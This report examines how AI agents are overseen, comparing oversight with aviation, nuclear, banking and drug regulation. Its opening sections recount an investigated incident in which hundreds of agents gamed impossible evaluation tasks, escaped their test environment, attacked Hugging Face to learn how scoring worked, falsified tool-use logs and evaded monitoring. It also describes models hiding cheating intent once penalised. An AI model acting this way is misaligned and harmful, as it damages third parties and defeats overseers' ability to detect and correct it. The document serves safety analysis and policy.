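The investigators used these records to reconstruct the attack in detail. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how one agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

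The investigators could also explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without completing their tasks, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier. A log of actions alone would probably not have revealed this mistake. The agents' written reasoning helped the investigators in much the same way that talking to a crew helps an airline's gatekeeper.

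METR estimates that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It provided a much larger set after METR pointed out the limitations of the first, and METR substantially revised its findings. METR still couldn't establish why many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It also couldn't run the internal model again to test it in similar situations, because OpenAI had locked the model away. According to The Decoder, METR has said that independent investigators need to be able to run such tests, and also need complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

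Some of the agents also tampered with the records. METR found false entries about tool use in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors used different records from the ones METR received. Either way, a flight recorder for AI agents would have to store its data where the agents can't change it.

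Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. This saved a lot of time but introduced errors. For example, the model overlooked a large amount of data when it made one chart, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of what they were doing. Some of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not exclude the possibility that the model had misled its investigators, a problem an airline doesn't have when it analyses a landing.

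### Warnings before the attack

METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the public account of the warning signs comes mainly from the company. In its technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it describes several signals before the attack and the one that finally led to an investigation:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
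| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

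The last alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Before the July outage, staff had twice found agents using message boards. At an airline, an analyst whose job was to look for trends should have noticed the repetition, even if each event seemed minor.

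OpenAI found other trends only afterwards. When it reviewed old records from a training run that contributed to the internal model, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. It also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. A company that tracked which tasks led to exceedances could have found this pattern earlier and removed the impossible tasks.

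OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most use of coding agents by its employees, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. Those evaluations were among the tests that most needed monitoring, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Monitoring a large share of activity, as an airline does when it covers 60% or 80% of its flights, is therefore not enough for an AI developer if the unmonitored part is the most dangerous.

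OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When OpenAI replayed the records of the attack through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already studied the attack and improved its monitoring based on what it learned. A better test came in September, when a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case that OpenAI reported about itself.

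An early alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who want to continue therefore bear the burden of proof, much as a bank with too many exceptions does under the Basel rules.

Airlines can analyse their data monthly because cockpit alarms deal with immediate danger and one crew's mistake rarely spreads to other aircraft the same day. On 11 July, agents were able to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers about 12 hours after the first agent found a way to read its private data. An AI developer needs automatic alarms that can stop an agent within minutes, as well as a slower review of trends.

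### How agent logs differ from flight data

An airline can use physics and investigations of the many accidents in which aircraft ran off runways to decide where to set its limits. An aircraft's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so one that touches down at 165 knots instead of 140 has 39% more energy for its brakes to absorb. No equation relates the number of records the example agent changes to the harm it might do, so the limit of 50 records is a guess. The company would have to adjust it as it learned which exceedances led to real problems.

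A limit based on permissions is easier to justify, because the company can say exactly which files the agent may open. But it misses harm done through permitted actions, such as when the agent combines ten customers' files and sends the result to an approved business partner. Anomaly detection might catch this, but only if the behavior is unusual for that agent.

Agent logs also contain much more private information than flight data. After an airline removes the crew's names, the remaining speeds and altitudes are still useful. The example agent's logs may contain contracts, medical details and private messages that identify people even without their names. The company could give its monitoring software only a list of the tools the agent used and the number of records it changed. A gatekeeper could then open the full log when a serious exceedance justified it. Developers also have secrets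 to protect. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents often wrote openly about cheating. They were trying to deceive the scoring software, apparently on the assumption that it would not read their reasoning. Monitors can't rely on such openness. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

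Punishment can make this worse, as it can with pilots. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. A developer can still train a model to stop taking bad actions, as an airline retrains a pilot, but it should avoid penalising the written reasoning that its monitors depend on.

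### Reporting near misses

Aviation also collects reports from people. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

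Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for something similar for AI, with standard reports that state what the agent's task was, which boundary it crossed, how people contained it and what effects followed. One of its examples comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July, agents in the institute's cybersecurity tests took unauthorized actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm and published the results. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards for the tests, so the rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary products would take such actions.

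Governments have started to build reporting systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October a White House task force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process for this. On 16 October, three American agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without being told to. This definition includes near misses, since it does not require harm.

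Existing laws are less suited to near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials considered the Hugging Face attack to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If an attack by about 700 agents on another company doesn't qualify, few near misses will. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, those rules may not apply to the internal model that did most of the damage.

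Companies also report incidents voluntarily. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents in September along with its own reporting framework. A company that designs its own framework can decide what to include, and a company with more reports may just be looking harder, so outsiders can't use the number of reports to compare its safety with a competitor's.

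When people run an open model (one that anybody can download) on their own computers, no developer holds the logs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want independent incident reporting to cover open models and the agents that people build with them. One way to do this could be to follow aviation's confidential reporting system, which accepts reports from anyone who sees a problem, including people who don't work for an airline.

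### Should reports be protected from lawsuits?

A developer that investigates an incident thoroughly creates evidence that victims can use against it in court, so its lawyers may advise it to write down and share as little as possible. If the law barred courts from using incident reports against the companies that submit them, those companies would have less reason to hide what went wrong, and competitors could fix the same weakness in their own systems.

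Fear of discouraging disclosure can affect outside investigators too. METR acknowledges that it considered whether a critical report would make AI companies less willing to invite investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on a company's goodwill for access.

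One argument against protection is that it could harm victims. Hugging Face did nothing to cause the tests that led to the attack, and it may need OpenAI's records to prove its losses. Another is that the risk of paying damages gives developers a reason to prevent incidents. If a company could avoid damages by filing a report, it might save money by running risky tests and reporting the results.

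Aviation isn't a precedent for such broad protection either. Its rules mainly shield pilots and airlines from punishment by employers and regulators, and an airline must still compensate injured passengers. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed many incidents without special protection, which suggests such protection isn't always necessary. However, OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack only after Hugging Face had made the breach public, and nobody knows how many incidents other companies have left undisclosed.

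American law on accident investigations offers a compromise. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence, but they can obtain the underlying facts. For AI, courts could similarly exclude a company's incident report while giving victims access to the logs. Protection could be generous for reports of near misses that harmed nobody, because the public would lose little.

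Any protection would also need an exception for gross negligence. Somebody might have to decide, for example, whether letting a test continue after an alert like the one on 27 June was an honest misjudgement or something worse. An airline's safety manager can make a first assessment of a pilot's conduct, but an AI company should not judge its own conduct.

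## What regulators found when AI entered their own industries

Regulators of reactors, banks, medicines and aircraft have had to decide how their rules apply to AI, because the companies they supervise want to use it. Most applied their existing principles to AI models that stay fixed after approval and do one defined job. They were much more cautious about models that keep learning in use and about generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

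### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a set of safety assessment principles that its inspectors use to judge each operator's safety case. It commissioned Adelard, a safety consultancy, to find out which principles would be hard to apply to AI. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard concluded that the principles were sound but that inspectors would need new guidance to interpret several of them:

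| What the principles ask for | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|
| Operators understand their safety systems | Nobody can trace a neural network's decision step by step |
| Analysis and data show that a system is reliable | Tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs |
| Designers avoid complexity | The operator would probably have to show that nothing simpler than AI could do the job |
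| Nobody can alter a safety system except through controlled maintenance | A system that learns in service alters itself |
| Plants depend as little as possible on human action | A person who supervises the AI adds to that dependence |

For the first problem, Adelard proposed three levels of understanding, with higher levels required for systems that have more autonomy or matter more to safety. At the lowest level, operators know how often the system fails in their application and whether it keeps learning. At the middle level, they also know what its training data covered, so they can tell when it is operating outside that data. Adelard's example was a robot vehicle that had never been trained in snow. At the highest level, people can follow individual decisions in detail, which Adelard thought was beyond most commercial products in 2021. Even the middle level is hard to reach with a large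 language model, because its training data is too large and varied for anyone to say exactly which tasks lie outside it.

ONR also asks for evidence that the developer built a safety system's software well, and for independent experts to check the finished product. Adelard found several ways to interpret this. Each kind of evidence might have to be sufficient by itself, or the experts might only need to probe the weak points in the developer's case. ONR didn't explain in its documents what each check was supposed to prove, so Adelard struggled to work out what could replace a check that doesn't suit AI. An AI developer who borrows nuclear checks without the reasons for them will have the same difficulty.

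The principle about human action conflicts with the common practice of having a person supervise an AI system to make it safer. For faults that develop quickly, ONR's principles call for safety systems that need no human intervention for 30 minutes. Under that rule, a human reviewer could not count as a safeguard against an AI system that can do serious harm within half an hour. Adelard pointed out that the principle may assume engineered systems are more reliable than people, and suggested clarifying how it applies to AI.

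Adelard recommended starting with systems that only advise an operator. It sketched a scale from 1 to 4 for how hard a system would be to assure, based on its autonomy and its importance to safety. A system that advises on a minor matter would be at level 1. An alarm system that detects faults in the reactor core would be at level 3 even though it only gives advice, and a fully autonomous protection system would be at level 4.

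ONR has since funded research on a regulatory sandbox, in which Adelard prepared example safety cases for AI systems. In 2024 ONR published its approach to AI and, with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators, a paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. In ONR's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard wrote that to assure a system that keeps learning, an operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considered this infeasible in most cases and generally assumed that training would end before the system entered service. It also advised analysing the whole system, including its monitors and human operators, before the AI component.

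Both studies assume a fixed model, but they are advice to ONR, so this assumption does not ban learning systems. Adelard's 2026 report discusses possible uses for generative AI, such as summarising plant data and drafting safety cases. It also warns that commercial products will increasingly contain code written by language models. Operators could therefore come to depend on code written by a generative model without having decided to use one.

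### Banking

From 2011 to 2026, American supervisors judged how banks managed their models by guidance known as SR 11-7. It applied to models of many kinds, such as one that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay a loan. Under SR 11-7, a bank had to validate such a model in three ways:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Experts examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They might ask why it treats a borrower's postcode as a sign of risk.
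- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks that the model still works as its customers, products and markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, for example by counting how many borrowers failed to repay. Backtesting is one form of this.

The guidance also called for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts with the skill to find a model's faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed.

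On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and all three kinds of validation, but is less demanding. SR 11-7 called for reviewing each model at least once a year, whereas banks can now decide how often to validate a model based on its risks. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

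A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models are still covered. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticized the exclusion for leaving banks to work out many of the risks of AI, especially of agents, for themselves.

The agencies' reason would justify leaving out detailed instructions, which could soon be out of date. It is a weaker reason for leaving out general principles, since at least two of the three kinds of validation would work for the example agent. A bank could compare the agent's failures with the developer's forecast and repeat the comparison as the agent's tasks changed. Conceptual soundness is harder to judge because no theory explains why a language model should handle an unfamiliar document correctly. But the new guidance already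 accepts that theory is of limited use for some models and suggests alternatives, such as comparing a model with others.

By June, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. They asked whether banks had "kill switches" for shutting it down, and relied on existing frameworks such as model risk management rather than waiting for new guidance. By October, they were asking how banks limited what their AI agents could do and whether banks could trace the agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

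On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says examiners should judge a system mainly by what its actions could lead to, how autonomous it is and how well people oversee it. An agent that can start a customer's payment may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can sort uses into four tiers using seven factors, including whether an action is reversible and how sensitive the data is. Tier 1, the riskiest, is for systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

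The OCC also recognised that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if someone changes its model or prompts. Steptoe adds that an agent's risk can change when a bank gives it more authority, even if the model stays the same.

The framework creates no new requirements, so it sets no failure rate that a bank's agent must meet, but it should still influence what banks record. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists considerations for banks, including keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions and having ways to suspend the system and reverse the harm. Those records would also give a bank the data it needs for outcomes analysis.

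### Drug manufacturing

The European Commission opened a consultation on 7 July 2025 on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had drafted it with an international group of medicines inspectorates, as RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported. The draft is stricter than the American banking guidance. In critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only AI models that are static (they don't learn from new data in use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output).

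These conditions would exclude generative AI and continuously learning models from critical uses. A manufacturer could still use a language model for less critical work, such as drafting training materials, if a qualified person checks that the output is suitable.

Deterministic models are easier to test. Suppose a model misjudges a particular image of a cracked vial on one attempt in ten. A single test with that image has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same image, so one test shows how it will handle that image. The test doesn't show how the model will handle a slightly different image, so a deterministic model can still be unreliable. The manufacturer needs a representative set of test images in either case.

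Much of the draft covers this kind of testing. The manufacturer must define the model's intended use and the full range of inputs it will receive, including rare ones. It must set the pass mark before the test and keep the test data separate from the training data. Once the model is in use, the manufacturer must monitor whether the inputs still resemble the test data. These steps would give an AI developer much of what it needs to describe an operational profile.

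The draft also offers a rule for choosing the pass mark. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 97% of cracked vials, the model must find at least 97%. To apply this rule, the manufacturer has to measure how well its inspectors perform, which it may never have done. The rule would suit the example agent when it takes over work that employees already do, but it can't be used to set a pass mark for tasks that nobody did before.

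The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), which said in February that it expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. Many of the organisations that responded objected to banning particular technologies such as language models. They wanted the rules to depend on how a company uses the model and how much harm a mistake could do. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July as part of its reassessment of the restriction, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The annex was still a draft in October, when IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves the drug industry, updated its *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

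The critics have a point, because a language model that suggests which batches to inspect more closely may be less dangerous than a simple fixed model that releases batches by itself. But a rule based on risk works only if inspectors can tell whether a company has controlled the risk. A ban on one kind of model in critical uses is cruder but much easier to enforce. EMA could combine the two approaches by allowing generative models in critical uses only when a separate, conventional test can catch their mistakes.

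### Medical device updates approved in advance

American medical device rules offer a way to approve a model that will change. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let manufacturers avoid this for changes that the FDA has approved in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, published in December 2024, recommends three parts:

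1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how the manufacturer will release it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the model on images from two more types of scanner and release the new version if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fresh set of scans. The company would need a new authorisation to make the software detect tumours as well, because that would change the device's intended use.

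The FDA allows plans to include automatic updates and updates that adapt a device to one hospital. It is therefore more open than the draft Annex 22 to models that change in use. But the manufacturer has to describe the changes beforehand, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

A plan can also permit a slow decline if its tests compare each version only with the previous one. Suppose the example agent's developer may release any version whose success rate is at most half a percentage point below the previous version's. After 12 monthly updates that each use the full allowance, the success rate would fall from 96% to 90%, although every update followed the plan. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each version with the one the regulator originally approved.

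The example agent's developer could write a plan for modest changes, such as teaching the agent to read a new type of invoice. A switch to a new general-purpose model would be hard to plan for, because the developer might not know which behaviours had changed. Predetermined plans therefore suit regular improvements to a narrow product better than a move to a new generation of models.

### AI evidence in drug decisions

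The FDA has a different approach for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its draft guidance of January 2025 sets out a framework for judging whether a model is credible, meaning that there is enough evidence to trust its output in a particular context of use. A company follows seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, including what other evidence will help to answer the question.
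3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which patients are unlikely to have a life-threatening reaction to a drug and can therefore go home after receiving it. The risk is high because the model's output alone determines the decision and a mistake could kill a patient. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could also harm a patient, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample of vials before release, so the model has less influence.

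If the evidence is too weak for the intended use, the company can collect more, change the model, or reduce the model's influence by adding another source of evidence. Similarly, if a company can't show that the example agent handles refunds reliably enough, it could let the agent recommend refunds and have an employee decide. This lowers the risk only if the employee examines each case instead of approving whatever the agent recommends.

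The framework applies to one use at a time. A company that shows a model can estimate the volume in a vial has shown nothing about whether the model can predict a patient's reaction to the drug.

### Aviation

Developers can't trace requirements through a neural network, as they must for ordinary software under DO-178C, because no particular group of its weights corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain". Aviation regulators therefore have to find other evidence that could justify the same confidence.

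In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes learned AI, which is trained before use and then stays fixed, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA plans to treat the two separately and to introduce AI step by step, starting where a failure would do less harm. It also wants engineers to avoid treating AI as a person, so that the people who design and operate a system remain responsible for it.

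The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed more detailed guidance. It places AI systems on three levels, according to whether they assist people, work with them in a team or act largely on their own. The 2024 edition covers only the first two levels, and only models that developers freeze before approval. In November 2025 EASA began to turn the guidance into formal specifications with its first regulatory proposal on AI.

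EASA's main addition is "learning assurance", which covers the steps between a requirement and a trained model. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as runway types, weather and light, and then has to show that the data covers those conditions, that the training process was sound and that the model performs well on data it hasn't seen. Finally, the developer tests the model again on the aircraft's hardware, because converting it to run there can change its behaviour.

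Learning in service is a problem for aviation because it limits the evidence available for any one model. Suppose an airline flies 100 aircraft with the same fixed model for 3,000 hours each, and the model never fails. If the flights are independent, the airline has 300,000 hours of evidence, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours. If each aircraft's model learns separately, the airline soon has 100 different models. Each has at most 3,000 hours of direct evidence, which supports only a rate below one in 1,000 hours. Even that overstates the evidence, because each model keeps changing during those hours.

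The FAA's roadmap is a plan and EASA's proposal is not yet binding, so neither counts as experience in certifying learning systems. Both show which systems the regulators expect to handle first.

### What the regulators accepted

In all these cases, regulators or their advisers kept their main principles. They differed more in what they added and what they left out:

| Industry | Kept | Added or proposed | Restricted or left out |
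|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear (advice to ONR) | Safety assessment principles | Guidance on data and levels of understanding | Models that learn in service |
| US banking | Three kinds of validation for most models | A separate framework for examiners | Generative AI and agents, left out of the main guidance |
| EU drug manufacturing (draft) | Validation for an intended use | Rules on test data and monitoring inputs | Generative and learning models in critical uses |
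| US medical devices | Authorisation before sale | Advance approval of specified updates | Changes outside the plan |
| US and EU aviation | Approval before use | Assurance of data and training | Models that learn in service, for now |

Regulators have mostly accepted fixed models with narrow uses. The FDA is a partial exception. It allows the model in a medical device to change, but only in ways that the manufacturer has described in a plan and the FDA has approved. The OCC's framework covers agents that change, but it only sets out what examiners should consider and doesn't approve any system.

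Leaving a technology out of guidance has very different effects from prohibiting it. Under the draft Annex 22, a manufacturer could not let a language model decide whether to release a batch of medicine. The American banking guidance doesn't stop a bank from letting an agent make payments, but it doesn't explain how to validate the agent. Banks therefore had less guidance for their newest and least understood models than for their ordinary ones, at least until the OCC issued its framework in November.

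Fixed models help regulators because conditions stay more stable, and narrow uses help because the developer can write down an operational profile. A general-purpose model has neither advantage when its developer replaces it every few months and its users keep finding new tasks for it.

A company can make a general-purpose model more like the systems that regulators accept. For the example agent, it could use one fixed version of the model, give the agent a short list of tools and define which tasks it may do. It would then have to retest the agent whenever any of these changed. A company that rents the model over the internet also needs the developer to promise to keep that version available, since the developer could otherwise withdraw it and the test evidence would no longer apply.

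This approach creates a security risk because attackers can keep finding new attacks while the model stays the same. If someone discovers a planted instruction that the example agent always follows, keeping the approved version leaves every copy open to the attack. The FDA's approach suggests a compromise in which the developer and regulator agree in advance on a quick test for urgent security fixes and require slower testing for anything that adds new abilities.

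Approving each use separately could also miss a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in one model that a bank uses for 50 applications. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve already asks banks to consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data or assumptions. The same reasoning applies to agents that share a model, although the guidance excludes them.

Several of the regulators rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes, which becomes expensive when an agent performs many tasks. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each of the example agent's 1,000 daily tasks, the reviews take 33 hours a day, more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. A company that hires fewer reviewers must check only some tasks or check them all less carefully. It could reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, and use automatic limits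 for the rest.

These regulators approve or examine a device, a manufacturing process or a bank's use of a model, each with a stated purpose. None has a procedure for declaring a general-purpose model safe for whatever its users might ask. Their procedures are therefore useful precedents for a company that gives an agent a defined job, but much weaker ones for a developer that releases an assistant to millions of people who decide how to use it.

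## Comparative studies of who checks and what follows a failure

A sound method is of little use unless somebody independent applies it and a bad result changes what the company may do. A few researchers have compared how different industries arrange this. Since the summer of 2026, governments, companies and campaigners have proposed many ways to arrange it for AI.

### Risk modelling in five industries

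The broadest comparison is *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the malware studies. It reviews published work on nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that regulators often require companies to model their risks and that international bodies often write the standards for doing so.

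They also found that every industry combines estimates of how likely accidents are with tests that ignore likelihood. Aircraft makers, for example, must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, but supervisors also make them test their finances against an imagined recession or market crash.

The strictest of the five is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight. The Navy certifies a submarine only on evidence that somebody can verify, such as a measurement or a test of the hull, so a probability estimate doesn't count. If the evidence is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, however well the builders did the work. Under a similar rule, the example agent's company could not let the agent make payments until it had a record of testing each safeguard. An expert's opinion that the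 monitor catches nine harmful actions in ten would not be enough.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI also needs both kinds of analysis, and that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. They accept that nobody can prove this for current AI models. Developers can't list every accident that a general-purpose model must survive, a model may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. They therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

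The other industries do not achieve a probability of zero, as Fukushima showed. A developer could more realistically apply deterministic tests to the safeguards around a model, such as checking that the example agent's permissions program rejects every file outside the approved list.

The survey describes what the industries do, but it doesn't measure how much safer risk modelling made them. All five use risk modelling, so there is no industry without it for comparison. Cybersecurity also fits the pattern poorly, because its main deterministic tool scores the severity of a software flaw, which doesn't show that any system would withstand an attack.

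### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. Only one of her four categories covers domestic safety regulation. The others cover the early development of nuclear technology, international security and international agreements, and much of the review therefore concerns weapons and diplomacy.

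Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has many, that software is harder to detect than a weapons programme, and that private companies do much of the work on AI. Hatz replies that most writers who make the comparison don't need the two technologies to be alike. They use nuclear history to describe strategic problems precisely, to learn which policies failed, and to get ambitious proposals considered.

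The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An international AI inspectorate could fail for the same reason if it protected one country's lead. Another study found that countries need a high degree of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because each side risks revealing secrets. Competing AI companies would face the same problem if they inspected one another.

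Hatz shows that the analogy helps people think about AI governance, but not that any nuclear institution would work for AI. By requiring recommendations, she probably also selected for authors who already found the comparison useful.

### Interviews with machine-learning practitioners

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They asked them what they thought of two methods from safety engineering. The first, STPA, is the search for unsafe commands that Carlucci and colleagues later applied to coding agents. In the second, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part or step could fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide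 what to fix first.

For the example agent, a common formatting mistake might score 2 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 2 for detection, giving an overall score of 32 (2 × 8 × 2). A leak of every customer's records might score 10, 1 and 3, giving 30. Going by the overall scores, the company would fix the formatting first, so it should also treat any failure with a very high severity score as urgent, whatever its overall score.

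The practitioners did not try either method. An interviewer explained each one in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten minutes. None was an expert in safety engineering, and only two were engineers. They thought the methods could give their work a useful structure, but these were first impressions.

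The practitioners had much more experience of the obstacles inside their companies. Product teams earned credit for launching products, so they saw risk assessment as a delay. Some ethics reviews were optional. It was often unclear who should check a dataset that several teams used, and people who found a risk did not always have the authority to get it fixed. In an earlier study of eight practitioners, Martelaro and colleagues also blamed weak incentives and the pace of the industry. They were more pessimistic about the methods, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

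Later researchers have worked on the methods themselves. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) is about hazard analysis for AI systems, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method try STPA on a narrow case. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. Such a trial would be better evidence than interviews, especially if the company published what it found and what it changed as a result.

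The organisational problems persisted after 2022. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice.

### Four conditions for an effective check

Banking, pharmaceuticals, aviation and nuclear power use different methods, but their checks depend on the same four conditions. An independent examiner reviews the system, has access to the data, compares the system with a common standard, and can impose a consequence if it fails.

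| | Examiner | Access | Standard | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Bank supervisors | Trading results and model records | Basel Committee and national rules | More capital, or loss of permission to use the model |
| Drug manufacturing | Medicines inspectors | Factories and batch records | Regulators' manufacturing rules | Recall or a halt to sales |
| Aviation | Aviation authorities | Design evidence and airline records | International and national rules | Grounding or loss of a licence |
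| Nuclear power | Nuclear regulators | Plants and their records | National rules and international guidance | Fines or shutdown |
| AI, late 2026 | Mainly the developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | Mostly what the developer agrees to show | Mostly the developer's own policy | Mostly the developer's choice, with legal penalties in some places |

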